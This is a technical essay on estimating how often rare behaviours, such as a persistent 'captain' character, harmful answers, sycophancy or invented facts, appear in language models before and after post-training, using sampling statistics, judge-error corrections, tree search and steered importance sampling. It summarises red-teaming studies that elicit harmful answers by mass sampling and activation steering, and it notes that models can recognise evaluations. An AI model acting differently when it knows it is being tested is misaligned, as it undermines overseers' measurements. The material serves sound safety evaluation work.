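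Models that lost solutions during post-training often did better on the first attempt. On a leg-counting task, ProRL solved 28% of questions in one attempt, compared with 4% for its starting model. With 1,024 attempts, the starting model reached 40%, while ProRL stayed at the 30% it had reached after two. If a character behaved like those lost solutions, a tester who drew only a few samples from each model would not notice the loss.

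Wu and colleagues call a question "shrinkage" if the starting model solved it but the trained model produced no passing answer in the attempts allowed. The word can suggest more than the data support, because a model that fails every attempt may still succeed if given more. On a dice task in their own study, the starting model solved none of the questions with four attempts at each, 54% with 2,048 and all of them with 8,192. Similarly, ProRL could still have a success rate of up to about 0.3% on any one of the leg-counting questions it missed 1,024 times.

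The decoder may also explain some losses. All the models used top-p sampling at 0.95. If training pushes a necessary token just below the cutoff, a solution that used to appear occasionally is no longer sampled, even though its probability before the cutoff is applied has hardly changed.

Wu and colleagues prove that when the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the KL-regularised optimum never makes a correct answer less likely, so it cannot explain the losses. Zhou attributes losses like these to the small number of answers sampled for each problem during training. If 1% of a model's answers to a problem are correct, 92% of groups of eight contain no correct answer. Updates from other problems can then make the correct answers rarer before training has reinforced them. This mechanism is plausible, but Wu and colleagues compared complete training recipes and didn't isolate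 the cause.

Training would have rewarded these answers. The captain receives less reward than the other characters, so he has even less protection. But a character can express himself in far more ways than there are correct answers to a mathematics question, which might make him harder to lose. The counts are evidence that rare behaviour can stop appearing in samples, but we can't use them to estimate the captain's rate.

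Varied wording is a poor guide to how many characters remain in a model. Wu and colleagues measured entropy, which is higher when probability is spread more evenly. Average entropy over next tokens rose from 0.44 in the starting model to 0.52 in ProRL, while entropy over final answers fell from 1.30 to 0.66. The model's answers had become more predictable even though its wording had become less so. Likewise, an assistant could vary its phrasing between answers and still be the same character each time.

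### Supervised training and longer training

Wu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same set of problems with either supervised training on written solutions or DAPO, a variant of GRPO. With 256 attempts per question, the supervised model solved at least as many questions as the starting model on all six test sets, while the DAPO model solved fewer than the starting model on four. On the Minerva test set, the DAPO model solved 41% of questions on the first attempt and the supervised model solved 36%. With 256 attempts, the DAPO model solved 55%, the supervised model 67% and the starting model 63%. The supervised model also lost some solutions, but made up for them with new ones. On Minerva, it lost 18 and gained 28.

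*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives an argument that points the other way. It describes a model with an old cluster of behaviour and a new one that training is meant to move. Supervised training makes the model cover everything in its examples, which draws probability away from the old cluster. Reinforcement learning can move the new cluster and leave the old one alone. The two accounts are compatible, because one concerns coverage of the task in training and the other concerns knowledge outside it. The captain is part of the task if the training prompts include questions about who is speaking. If they are all mathematics problems, he is outside it, and the model might forget or retain him.

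Researchers also dispute whether long training reverses the losses. Yao and colleagues argue that it can. In their account, training first reinforces good answers that the model already gives often, and does little to reinforce better but rare ones. Once the common answers are close to their maximum probability, their probability grows more slowly. If the model then happens to sample a better answer, that answer's positive advantage can raise its probability and lower that of the previously favoured answer. Yao and colleagues also cite ProRL's finding that prolonged training reached new regions of solutions.

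Wu and colleagues tested ProRL models and still found more losses than gains. Part of the disagreement may come from scoring. The starting model often wrote correct answers in a format that the automatic checker rejected, so some apparent gains in ability may have been gains in formatting. Wu and colleagues clarified the instructions and accepted more formats. ProRL did keep real advantages on three tasks up to the largest budget. In a separate DAPO run, however, longer training increased the number of olympiad questions lost from 22 at step 30 to 61 at step 300, and reduced the number gained from 13 to 5.

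Even if Yao and colleagues are right, their second stage would not restore the captain's probability in this example. A rare answer becomes more likely when the model samples it and it receives more reward than the alternatives, but the captain receives less. A rare character who was better than the assistant at some rewarded task could recover if the model still sampled him occasionally.

### Measurements on characters

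In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied characters directly, but asked for them by description. They wrote 1,144 profiles, each with 26 attributes such as age, country, politics and hobbies, and had eight post-trained models play the characters. The characters each answered a 44-question personality test, judged 131 moral scenarios and introduced themselves three times. The study compared their personality test answers with those of 2,058 people in the United States.

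Their main measure, coverage, treats each set of test answers as a point in a 44-dimensional space. They drew a sphere around each human point, reaching to one of the nearest other humans, and coverage is the share of these spheres that contained at least one simulated character. It ranged from 0.06 to 0.80 across the eight models, and adding more profiles barely raised it. The model that scored 0.06 gave its characters varied answers, but almost none of them resembled the people in the comparison group, so low coverage doesn't always mean that the characters were alike.

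Further training to play characters lowered coverage. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 0.47, while a version trained on characters from literature scored 0.16, with the middle option making up 84% of its answers. For Qwen3-32B, coverage fell from 0.64 to 0.56 after supervised training on characters and to 0.38 after reinforcement learning. But the result depended on the task. The literary model had the narrowest range of answers on personality but the widest on the moral scenarios.

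All the starting models in these comparisons were already post-trained, so the falls in coverage reflect additional training, not what post-training did to the base models' characters. Xiao and colleagues make no larger claim, and they left out base models because a base model can't reliably follow an instruction to play someone. A low score wouldn't show whether the model lacked the character or had failed to follow the instruction.

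Richer character descriptions can also reduce the variety among characters, even when the weights stay the same. In *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) compared the internal activations that different character descriptions produced. In a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average distance between characters fell from 14.38 when the descriptions gave only age and gender to 5.90 with the richest descriptions. Comparisons of characters before and after training therefore have to use the same descriptions for both models.

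Low coverage also differs from a low probability. A model might play a hundred requested captains in nearly the same way and still produce one whenever a user asks, or it might play each of them distinctly on request but never produce one unasked. Xiao and colleagues measured how well the requested characters covered the range of real people, not the captain's elicitation probability at "Who am I talking to?"

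The captain's prompt avoids the difficulty with base models because it doesn't ask for a captain. Both models only have to continue the same text, provided the post-trained model receives it without chat formatting. A tester could sample both with the same decoder and count how often a captain appears. A second count with chat formatting would show how much his rarity depends on the format. But if the post-trained rate is near one in a million, a thousand samples from each model would be far too few to tell whether post-training removed the captain or only made him rare.

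## Defining the character as an event and counting it in samples

To count the captain's appearances, a tester has to define an appearance as an event that either happens or doesn't in each sampled answer. Before sampling begins, the tester has to write a criterion, choose the prompts, fix the decoder and test the judge, in that order. A tester who adjusts the criterion after reading the answers can get almost any count.

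### The criterion

A criterion has to say which features an answer must have. The answer "Aye, ye've reached the harbour office. How can I help?" is in the captain's voice, but the speaker doesn't claim to have a ship or a human body. One version of the criterion requires the speaker to say, in the first person and about himself, that he commands a ship and is human. Requiring him to speak about himself excludes an assistant that quotes a captain or writes a story about one. Gruffness is better left optional, because reward training may favour polite captains over gruff ones.

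The criterion also needs to specify how long the character must last, because an answer can begin in the captain's voice and continue "Only joking, I'm an AI assistant." If the captain has a 10% chance of dropping out after each sentence, only about 35% of the answers that open in his voice are still in it ten sentences later. A tester who counts openings would then report nearly three times the rate of a tester who requires ten more sentences. A clear rule might be that the speaker must make both claims within the first 100 tokens and retract neither within them.

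Many judges give a score, so the definition also needs a cutoff. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how often two models flattered the user or invented facts. A judge scored each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and again for coherence, and the answer counted only if both scores were at least 50. A test for the captain needs a similar coherence requirement, because at high temperatures a model sometimes produces gibberish, which shouldn't count as the character even if it contains "Ahoy".

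### Random prompts and random answers

The tester then chooses one fixed prompt, a distribution of prompts, or both. With a fixed prompt x, the only randomness is in the answers, and the quantity to estimate is the elicitation probability s(x). With prompts drawn from a distribution D, the quantity is the average

Σ_x D(x) × s(x)

which depends on D as much as on the model.

Published methods differ in whether they sample answers or prompts. Angell and colleagues hold the prompt fixed and sample answers. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, draw prompts at random, for example as strings of English words, and look only at the model's most probable next token. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, also draw random prompts and decode greedily. They warn that their probabilities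 hold for an artificial distribution of prompts and do not estimate how often users would see the behaviour. Rates from these different methods therefore can't be compared directly.

A result for one prompt may not hold for a paraphrase. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. They then estimated the chance of a harmful answer to each version by sampling from a less safe variant of the model under test. For Phi-4, the estimate for one request about spreading xenophobia was about one in a million, but it was 19% for the one of its 25 rewordings most likely to produce a harmful answer.

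When prompts are drawn at random, the number of different prompts matters more than the number of answers. Suppose the captain appears in half the answers to 1% of prompts and in no others, so his average rate is 0.5%. A tester who draws 1,000 prompts and samples one answer to each will miss him less than 1% of the time. With 10 prompts and 100 answers to each, the tester will miss him about 90% of the time, because most sets of ten contain none of the prompts that can produce him. The binomial formulas below apply only to independent draws, so using them for an average rate requires a fresh prompt for every answer.

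### The decoder

The decoder settings include the temperature, any truncation and the maximum length. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck et al., 2026) gives an example in which sampling the same model with the same prompt produced no harmful answers at temperature 0.7 and four at temperature 1.0. Temperature 1 without truncation is the natural choice for a claim about the model itself, and the product's own settings are the natural choice for a claim about a product. Any chat formatting or hidden instructions the product adds are part of the prompt, and the tester should record them too.

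### The judge's mistakes

The judge can be a keyword list, a trained classifier, a second language model with written instructions, or a person. Any of them will accept some answers that are not the captain's (false positives) and reject some that are (misses). *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) gives the rate that such a judge will report on average:

measured rate = TPR × x + FPR × (1 − x)

Here x is the true rate, TPR is the share of real captains that the judge accepts, and FPR is the share of all other answers that it accepts.

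Suppose the captain's true rate is one in a million and the judge wrongly accepts one ordinary answer in 10,000. Of ten million answers, about 10 are from the captain, but the judge also accepts about 1,000 ordinary ones. The measured rate is then about 101 in a million, with about a hundred false hits for each true one. Even if the judge missed half of the captain's answers, the measured rate would only fall to about 100.5 in a million.

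*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) derives the general rule that, for rare events, the relative error is roughly FPR/x, the false positive rate divided by the true rate. Simulations in *When Bayes goes bad* (2026), a paper on estimating prevalence from imperfect tests, also show that false positives account for most of the error when the true rate is very low.

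Epidemiologists have a standard correction for imperfect tests, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which solves the formula above for x:

x = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a correction of this kind, with both error rates estimated from hand-labelled answers and a confidence interval around the result. This correction works well for common behaviour. For the captain, the tester would subtract 100 in a million from 101 in a million, so a 1% error in the FPR would be as large as the captain's whole rate. Measuring the FPR that precisely requires about 10,000 observed false positives, and therefore about 100 million such answers.

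Reading the 1,010 flagged answers takes far less work. Every hit needs this second check, preferably by a person. A second automatic judge would remove fewer false positives than its error rate suggests, because two judges tend to make errors on the same answers. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* reports that false positives in content moderation are typically borderline cases and rarely harmless posts. For the captain, borderline cases might include a retired sailor, or an assistant that plays along with a joke for one sentence.

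Checking the hits does not reveal the misses, which are scattered among millions of rejected answers. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied an automatic judge that evaluated customer-transaction agents and caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect. In one test the judge reported a defect rate of zero, and the paper concludes that such a zero puts no limit on the true rate without independent human labels.

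A tester who has measured the judge's TPR can correct for it by collecting more answers. If the judge accepts a fifth of real captains, the tester needs five times as many answers to support the same limit. Finding captains to measure the TPR on is harder. The base model produces about 200 real ones in every 10,000 answers, but a captain that survived post-training might be politer or less talkative, and so easier to miss. The tester can add captains that people write and captains that the post-trained model writes on request. The TPR for a surviving captain will still be partly an assumption, because nobody has seen one yet.

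### What zero captains in 10,000 answers shows

If each answer independently has probability s of being the captain's, the chance of exactly k captains in N answers is

(N choose k) × sᵏ × (1 − s)ᴺ⁻ᵏ

where "N choose k" is the number of ways to pick which k answers are his. For k = 0 this reduces to (1 − s)ᴺ. The same expression, read as a function of s after the answers are in, is the likelihood, and it measures how well each possible rate fits what happened. For 10,000 answers without a captain it takes these values:

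| True rate | Chance of no captain in 10,000 answers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1 in a million | 99.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 36.8% |
| 3 in 10,000 | 5.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0045% |

A rate of zero fits the data best, but a rate of one in a million fits 99% as well. The data therefore give almost no reason to favor elimination over a very rare captain, and how much a tester should believe either depends on how plausible each was beforehand. Wu and Hilton similarly observe that a sample average of zero can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

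Finding no captains in 10,000 answers does limit how high their rate could be. The earlier 95% upper limit of about 3/N, which statisticians call the rule of three, is then about 3 in 10,000.

The exact version, which also covers counts above zero, is the Clopper–Pearson interval. Its upper end is the rate at which a count as low as the observed one, or lower, would have some small chosen probability. Its lower end is the rate at which a count as high as the observed one, or higher, would have that probability. With no hits the lower end is zero. A one-sided 95% limit uses 0.05 for the upper end, which gives

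1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3.0/N

A two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% at each end. Nazeri and colleagues keep that convention even when there are no hits, which gives an upper limit of about 3.7/N. For 10,000 clean answers, a reported "95% upper limit" may therefore be 3.0 in 10,000 (one-sided) or 3.7 in 10,000 (two-sided), and both are correct.

The 95% means that if many testers ran the same experiment, at most 5% of them would compute an upper limit below the true rate. The probability that this captain's rate is below 3 in 10,000 isn't necessarily 95%, because it again depends on what was plausible beforehand.

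A single confirmed captain in 10,000 answers gives a two-sided interval from about 1 in 400,000 to 5.6 in 10,000. The lower end is no longer zero, but the interval still covers a factor of more than 200. Ten captains give 4.8 to 18 in 10,000. (Angell and colleagues use this example in a footnote, where the upper end has lost a factor of ten and falls below the estimate itself.)

The rule of three also tells the tester how many answers to sample. To have a 95% chance of seeing a captain at least once when his rate is s, N must be about 3/s:

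| Answers sampled | Upper limit on the rate if none is the captain's | Chance of seeing a one-in-a-million captain |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 3 in a million | 63% |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in a million | 95% |

At 100 tokens per answer, three million answers require 300 million tokens for one prompt and one decoder setting. If the judge detects 80% of the captain's answers, the tester needs 3.75 million answers.

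These limits apply to one character that the tester chose in advance. Someone who searches the same 10,000 answers for twenty characters and finds none of them can't claim 95% confidence that all twenty limits hold. Dividing the 5% error rate by twenty restores that confidence but raises each limit from about 3/N to about 6/N. The tester should also fix N beforehand, because stopping when the interval looks good invalidates it. Nazeri and colleagues show that the ends of the interval jump abruptly as hits arrive.

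### Comparing the models before and after post-training

Suppose that 10,000 answers from the base model contain 200 captains and 10,000 from the post-trained model contain none. Dividing one rate by the other would give an infinite reduction, but the data support a much smaller claim. If post-training made the captain R times rarer, each captain found in the combined samples had a chance of about R/(R + 1) of coming from the base model. All 200 did. Setting

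(R / (R + 1))²⁰⁰ = 0.05

gives R ≈ 66. The two samples are therefore strong evidence that post-training made the captain at least 65 times or so rarer, and they put no upper limit on the reduction.

This result rules out some of the possibilities from the reward calculation. With the penalty coefficient β at 1, the captain's rate at the optimum was 0.75%, so 10,000 answers would contain the captain about 75 times. At β = 0.2 his rate was 1 in 7,300, and a sample of 10,000 would contain no captain about a quarter of the time. The sample would almost certainly contain no captain at β = 0.1 or below, and certainly none if he were gone, so the count can't distinguish these cases.

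Comparing two models can cancel some of the judge's error. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) explains that if a judge misses the same share of cases in both groups and produces almost no false positives, the misses cancel out of the ratio. The judge in that study made at most 3 false positives in 200 checked trials. This mattered little because the behaviour being measured occurred in at least 10.91% of cases. If a captain appeared in only one sample in a million, the same false positive rate would produce 15,000 false positives for each real case.

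Unchecked false positives make a large reduction look small. If the captain's frequency falls from 2% to one in a million, the true reduction is 20,000-fold. A judge with a false-positive rate of one in 10,000 would measure a fall from 2.01% to 0.0101%, or about 200-fold. Misses can make the reduction look too large. If the judge recognizes the base model's gruff captain but misses a polite one after post-training, part of the measured reduction will be a change in his manner.

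### Ten thousand answers to each harmful request

Angell and colleagues ran the largest of these fixed-prompt counts. They gave five post-trained models 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, such as how to write an email that tricks people into revealing bank details, without any wording meant to defeat the models' safeguards. Each model gave one greedy answer and 10,000 sampled answers at temperature 1 to each request. A small language model trained as a judge scored every answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and scores of 0.75 or more counted as harmful.

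| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Olmo-3-7B answered one of 313 requests harmfully under greedy decoding, and 56 of them harmfully at least once in 10,000 samples. The number of samples also changed which model looked safer. Llama-3.1-8B answered fewer requests harmfully than Qwen2.5-7B with few samples, but more after about a thousand samples per request.

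The two columns differ in the decoder as well as in the number of answers, because greedy decoding would give the same answer all 10,000 times. A single false positive in 10,000 answers is enough to put a request in the right-hand column. If the judge wrongly counted one safe answer in 10,000 as unsafe, about 63% of the requests that the model always answered safely would appear there. The 17.9% result for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the judge is much more accurate. If its mistakes were spread evenly over the requests, a false-positive rate above about 2 in 100,000 would alone have produced a higher figure. But the judge could be less reliable on another model's answers, and Angell and colleagues acknowledge that its errors may affect their estimates.

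Even if the judge made some errors, the table is good evidence that sampling one answer per prompt, or even a hundred, can miss behaviour that a model still has. It doesn't show how common surviving characters are, because each of the 313 prompts asks for the harmful behaviour, whereas "Who am I talking to?" doesn't ask for a captain. The comparison also has no base model, so it doesn't show how much post-training reduced any of these rates.

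### Sampling from real conversations

A developer whose product is already in use can use its real traffic as the distribution of prompts. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe how OpenAI does this in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They draw user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations with the current model, keep each conversation up to that message, and have the candidate model write the next answer. They use an automatic audit to look for new kinds of misbehaviour. They then set a fixed grader for each known kind, count the cases it flags, and repeat the measurement on real traffic after release. Both the prompts and the answers are random, so the result is an average rate over that traffic.

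The study covered about 1.3 million conversations with four models and 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The category closest to the captain covers answers in which the model claims first-hand physical experiences, possessions or contacts. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted about 15 such answers per 100,000, and the rate after release was about 35. The category doesn't distinguish an assistant making a stray claim about its weekend from a different character speaking, so neither figure measures how often a character appears.

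OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5 for its predictions, with the largest errors roughly ten times that. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was 21-fold and concerned answers in which the model used a web browser as a calculator and presented this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 such cases per 100,000 answers, and the rate after release was 35.2. The researchers attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one.

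Agreement between the two rates is weaker evidence that the graders are accurate, because the same graders label the answers before and after release. False positives that occur in both sets of answers make the forecast look accurate. A false-positive rate of one in 10,000 would add 10 cases per 100,000 to both rates.

OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A behaviour at that rate has a 37% chance of not occurring in 200,000 answers. Even if all 1.3 million conversations had gone to one model, there would have been a 27% chance that a one-in-a-million captain never appeared. Eshra and colleagues cite this limit as a reason to develop methods that steer towards the rare cases.

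Williams and colleagues replace the raw rate of K hits in N answers, K/N, with (K + ½)/(N + 1), called Jeffreys smoothing, so that they can compare rates by ratio without dividing by zero. With no hits in 200,000 answers, the smoothed rate is 2.5 in a million. Because the formula always adds half a hit, a smoothed rate above zero is not evidence that the behaviour exists.

A developer could add the captain as a twenty-first category with little extra work. The prompts would be realistic, which matters if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. When asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 labelled almost all of the conventional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real traffic and 5.1% of simulated traffic. But the simulation produces only one new answer per conversation, so it would miss a captain who emerges over several turns. The ChatGPT sample also leaves out business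 customers, conversations with attached files and users who don't let their data be used to improve models.

Outside testers can use public conversations instead. OpenAI's average error was a factor of 2.44 when it used 100,000 conversations from the WildChat dataset, compared with 1.75 when it used its own recent traffic. If the captain appeared in none of 100,000 answers, the upper limit on his average rate would be 3 in 100,000.

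### A lower bound from searching the tree of answers

Nazeri and colleagues developed a way to prove a lower bound on the probability of a rare behaviour without waiting for it to appear in a sample. The bound applies to one prompt, one setting of temperature and truncation, and a maximum answer length. They treat all possible answers as a tree in which each branch adds a token. The probability of an opening is the product of the token probabilities along its path. If the judge labels an opening harmful, every answer that begins with it counts as harmful, so they add the opening's full probability to the total. The sum over separate openings can't exceed the true probability of the behaviour.

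For example, suppose two openings qualify as the captain's, with probabilities of 3 and 2 in ten million, and neither is the beginning of the other. His rate is then at least 5 in ten million. Unlike a 95% confidence limit, this lower bound is certain as long as the judge is right about both openings.

The tree is far too large to search completely, so the search prioritises openings that are probable and whose internal activations resemble those of harmful answers. Prioritising the wrong openings would make the bound smaller and less useful but could not make it false.

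For Llama 3.2 3B and a question about how to rob a bank, a search with a budget of 1,000 tokens found a lower bound of 1.34 in a million at temperature 0.4. That would refute a claim that the rate is below one in a million at that setting. Other bounds were much smaller. For Phi-4 and a request about an explosive, the bound was about 2 in 10¹⁴ at temperature 1 with the decoder restricted to the ten most probable tokens. At temperature 0.2, the search found nothing.

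Ordinary sampling produced no harmful answers in these tests, but it used the same very small number of samples. Phi-4 gave only 12 answers in most settings, so the upper limit on its rate of harmful answers there is 26%.

The guarantee assumes that a harmful verdict remains correct however the answer continues. Most of the tests used keyword lists, which satisfy this assumption because a word that has appeared can't disappear, but which also count banned words in harmless sentences. A verdict that a captain has appeared can violate the assumption, because the next line may show that the captain was a joke. A criterion that judges only the first hundred tokens would satisfy it, because nothing later could change the verdict.

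With that repair, the search would have to find openings 100 tokens long, and the captain's probability would be spread over so many of them that no feasible search could add up a useful share of it. The method is better suited to an event that a few words can settle, such as a claim to be a ship's captain within the first ten tokens, than to a character that the model has to sustain.

In principle, the tree can also supply an upper bound: the captain's probability is at most 1 minus the total probability of all the complete answers that the judge has cleared. But each complete answer of appreciable length is so improbable that clearing a million of them would normally leave this bound close to 1. If the search finds no captain, the lower bound is zero.

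## Importance sampling over a model's answers

Direct sampling takes about three million answers to give a 95% chance of seeing a captain who appears once in a million answers, and nearly all of those answers come from the assistant. If the tester can read token probabilities, a different model can write the captain's answers, and the tester can calculate how likely the model under test was to write the same ones. A hundred answers are enough to estimate a rate of one in a million when conditions are good, but in bad conditions the estimate can be hundreds of times too low and show no sign of error.

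### Scoring a script

To score a captain's speech, whoever wrote it, a program runs the model under test over the prompt followed by the speech and multiplies the probabilities the model assigns to the speech's tokens.

Adding up the scores of different speeches gives a lower bound on the captain's probability:

P(K | x) ≥ P(y₁ | x) + P(y₂ | x) + … + P(yₘ | x)

The speeches have to be separate outcomes, which they are if the criterion and the tester's scoring both cover the first 100 tokens of each. Like the bound from a tree search, this bound is certain as long as the judge is right, and it is usually tiny. If the model gives each token of a 100-token speech a probability of 0.5, the speech has a probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹. Proving a rate of one in a million would take about 10²⁴ such speeches.

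It is tempting to score one speech before and after post-training and treat the difference as the change in the captain's rate. Wu and colleagues scored written solutions to mathematics problems in this way. They report perplexity, which is

exp(−average log probability per token)

so a perplexity of 2 corresponds to a typical token probability of one half. One group of questions came from the 2024 AIME, an American school competition, and consisted of those that ProRL's starting model had solved and ProRL had not. On solutions by Claude Sonnet 4, perplexity rose from 1.70 under the starting model to 2.12 under ProRL. The typical token's probability therefore fell from 0.59 to 0.47, which sounds modest. Over 1,000 tokens the change is

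(1.70 / 2.12)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁻⁹⁶

The chance of solving the questions did not necessarily fall by anything like that factor. On solutions by DeepSeek-R1 to the same group of questions, perplexity rose from 1.24 to 1.39, which is a factor of about 10⁻⁵⁰ over 1,000 tokens. Both figures can't be the change in the chance of success. They describe how likely each model is to write like Sonnet or like R1. (For olympiad questions that only ProRL had solved, perplexity went down, from 1.65 to 1.38 on Sonnet's solutions.)

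A character can stay exactly as common while each of his speeches becomes far less likely. Suppose the captain chooses between two equally likely words at each of 1,000 steps before training, and among three afterward. Each particular speech is then about 10¹⁷⁶ times less likely, because the same total probability is spread over far more speeches.

### Sampling from a proposal model

Importance sampling uses the scores without requiring anyone to list the speeches. Write p(y) for an answer's probability under the model under test and q(y) for its probability under a proposal model, which is a model that produces the captain often. Multiplying and dividing by q(y) changes nothing:

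s = Σ_{y ∈ K} p(y) = Σ_{y ∈ K} q(y) × p(y)/q(y)

The right-hand side is an average over the proposal's answers. The tester therefore samples N answers from the proposal, discards those that the judge rejects, gives each remaining one the importance weight w(y) = p(y)/q(y), and computes

ŝ = (1/N) × (sum of the weights of the captain's answers)

Over many repetitions, the average of ŝ is exactly s. Wu and Hilton apply the same identity to random prompts instead of random answers.

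The identity fails if the proposal can't produce some of the captain's answers, because no sample will include them. Angell and colleagues require q(y) > 0 for every answer with p(y) > 0. Estimating the captain's rate alone requires this only for answers in K. A softmax satisfies the condition, but top-p truncation can break it, so the tester should sample the proposal without truncation. The condition sets no minimum for q(y) above zero, but in practice a q(y) of 10⁻³⁰ is no more useful than zero.

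The variance of the estimate shows which proposal is best:

variance of ŝ = (1/N) × (Σ_{y ∈ K} p(y)²/q(y) − s²)

The variance of the estimate is zero when q(y) = p(y)/s for the captain's answers and q(y) = 0 for all others. This proposal produces only the captain's answers, in the same proportions as the model under test. Every weight equals s, so a single answer would be enough to determine the rate. But calculating q(y) requires knowing s, which is the rate being estimated. One could sample from this proposal without knowing s by running the model under test and keeping only the captain's answers, but that is the same as direct sampling.

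A realistic proposal might produce the captain in half its answers. If his true rate is one in a million and all his answers have the same weight, that weight is 2 in a million. About 50 of every 100 answers from the proposal will be the captain's, give or take 5, so the relative error is about 10%. Direct sampling would need about 100 of the captain's answers for the same precision, which would take about 100 million samples.

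The judge's false positives are much more damaging here than in direct sampling. The model under test writes ordinary answers almost all the time and the proposal writes them half the time, so an ordinary answer has an average weight of about 2. If the judge mistakes one of them for the captain's, it adds 2/100 to the estimate, which is 20,000 times the captain's true rate. Such an answer is easy to find because it has about a million times the weight of an answer that really is the captain's, so the tester should read the accepted answers in order of weight, heaviest first.

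### What unequal weights cost

In practice, answers have unequal weights. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that an answer's weight is a product over its tokens, so small differences compound. Only the spread in the weights harms the estimate, so a proposal that makes every captain speech more likely by the same factor doesn't hurt it, however large the factor.

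Suppose that the logarithm of each token's contribution to the weight varies with a standard deviation of 0.2, independently of the other tokens. Variances add, so over 200 tokens the log weight has a variance of 200 × 0.2² = 8. If log weights follow a bell curve with variance v, the average squared weight is eᵛ times the square of the average weight. With v = 8 that is e⁸, or about 3,000, and it multiplies the variance of the estimate by roughly the same amount. More exactly, for a proposal that produces the captain half the time, the number of answers needed for 10% error is 100 × (2eᵛ − 1):

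| Tokens with a spread of 0.2 | Variance of the log weight | eᵛ | Answers needed for 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (equal weights) | 0 | 1 | 100 |
| 20 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 345 |
| 100 | 4 | 55 | 11,000 |
| 200 | 8 | 3,000 | 600,000 |
| 400 | 16 | 8.9 million | 1.8 billion |

Importance sampling still takes less than a hundredth of the compute that direct sampling does at 200 tokens, but it takes 18 times as much at 400 tokens.

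With too few answers, the estimate will usually be too low. In the 200-token case, half of the captain's total probability comes from the most heavily weighted 1 in 430 of the proposal's captain answers. A tester who samples 100 answers gets about 50 captain answers, and there is an 89% chance that none of them is in that heavily weighted group. The average over many repetitions is still correct, but only because an occasional run gives an estimate that is far too high.

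The calculation treats tokens as independent, which they aren't, and uses a bell curve for convenience. It still shows why designing a proposal distribution mostly means keeping it close to the model under test.

### A steered proposal

Angell and colleagues build the proposal distribution from the model under test. They steer the model as it writes by shifting its activations (the numbers it computes between input and output) in a direction associated with the behaviour they want to measure. They can adjust the size of the shift, and a larger one produces more examples of the behaviour but makes the importance weights more uneven.

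They then bring the steered model back towards the original in two ways. The first is mixing. At each step, the proposal's token probabilities are

(1 − α) × steered probability + α × original probability

For any α above zero, each token multiplies the weight by at most 1/α. This bound is weak for long answers, since with α = 0.1 it reaches 10²⁰⁰ over 200 tokens. Mixing whole answers instead of tokens gives a much tighter bound. If the tester draws one answer in ten from the original model and weights each answer by its probability under that model divided by its probability under the mixture, no weight can exceed 10, and the method never needs much more than ten times as many answers as direct sampling.

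The other way is to switch models partway through each answer, so that the steered model writes only the opening and the original model writes the rest. From the switch onwards, each token has the same probability under both models, so its factor is 1 and it adds nothing to the spread of the weights. In the captain example above, a 20-token opening would reduce the variance of the log weight from 8 to 0.8. The original model may drop the character after the switch, but even if only one answer in twenty stayed in character, the tester would need about 4,400 answers for 10% error, far fewer than 600,000.

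The remaining step is to choose the steering strength, the mixing share and the point of the switch. The ideal settings are those that come closest to the best possible proposal, measured by KL divergence. Angell and colleagues estimate this with the cross-entropy method. They generate answers using randomly chosen settings, keep the ones that show the behaviour, and compute for each candidate setting

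−(1/k) × Σ w(yᵢ) × log q(yᵢ)

where k is the number of answers generated, the sum covers the answers kept, w is the weight relative to the random settings, and q is the probability under the candidate. The lowest value wins. Each candidate only has to score existing answers, so comparing settings requires no new sampling. Angell and colleagues chose one proposal for each model using a tenth of the StrongREJECT requests, then used it on all of them.

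Importance-sampling estimates from 1,000 answers per request mostly agreed with estimates from 10,000 direct samples. Overall, the method was estimated to need 10 to 20 times fewer answers than direct sampling, with 500 enough for probabilities around one in 10,000. For all five models, the chosen proposal had a lower error than proposals using the other steering strengths tested.

The tests on traits are closer to the captain's case because their prompts don't ask for anything harmful. Angell and colleagues used 20 leading questions to test for sycophancy and 20 to test for invented facts, such as a request to describe the mating habits of an octopus that doesn't exist. On Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size. As one would hope, it helped more with sycophancy, the rarer trait on these questions. But an assistant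 can show either trait while speaking as itself, so these tests still differ from looking for a different speaker.

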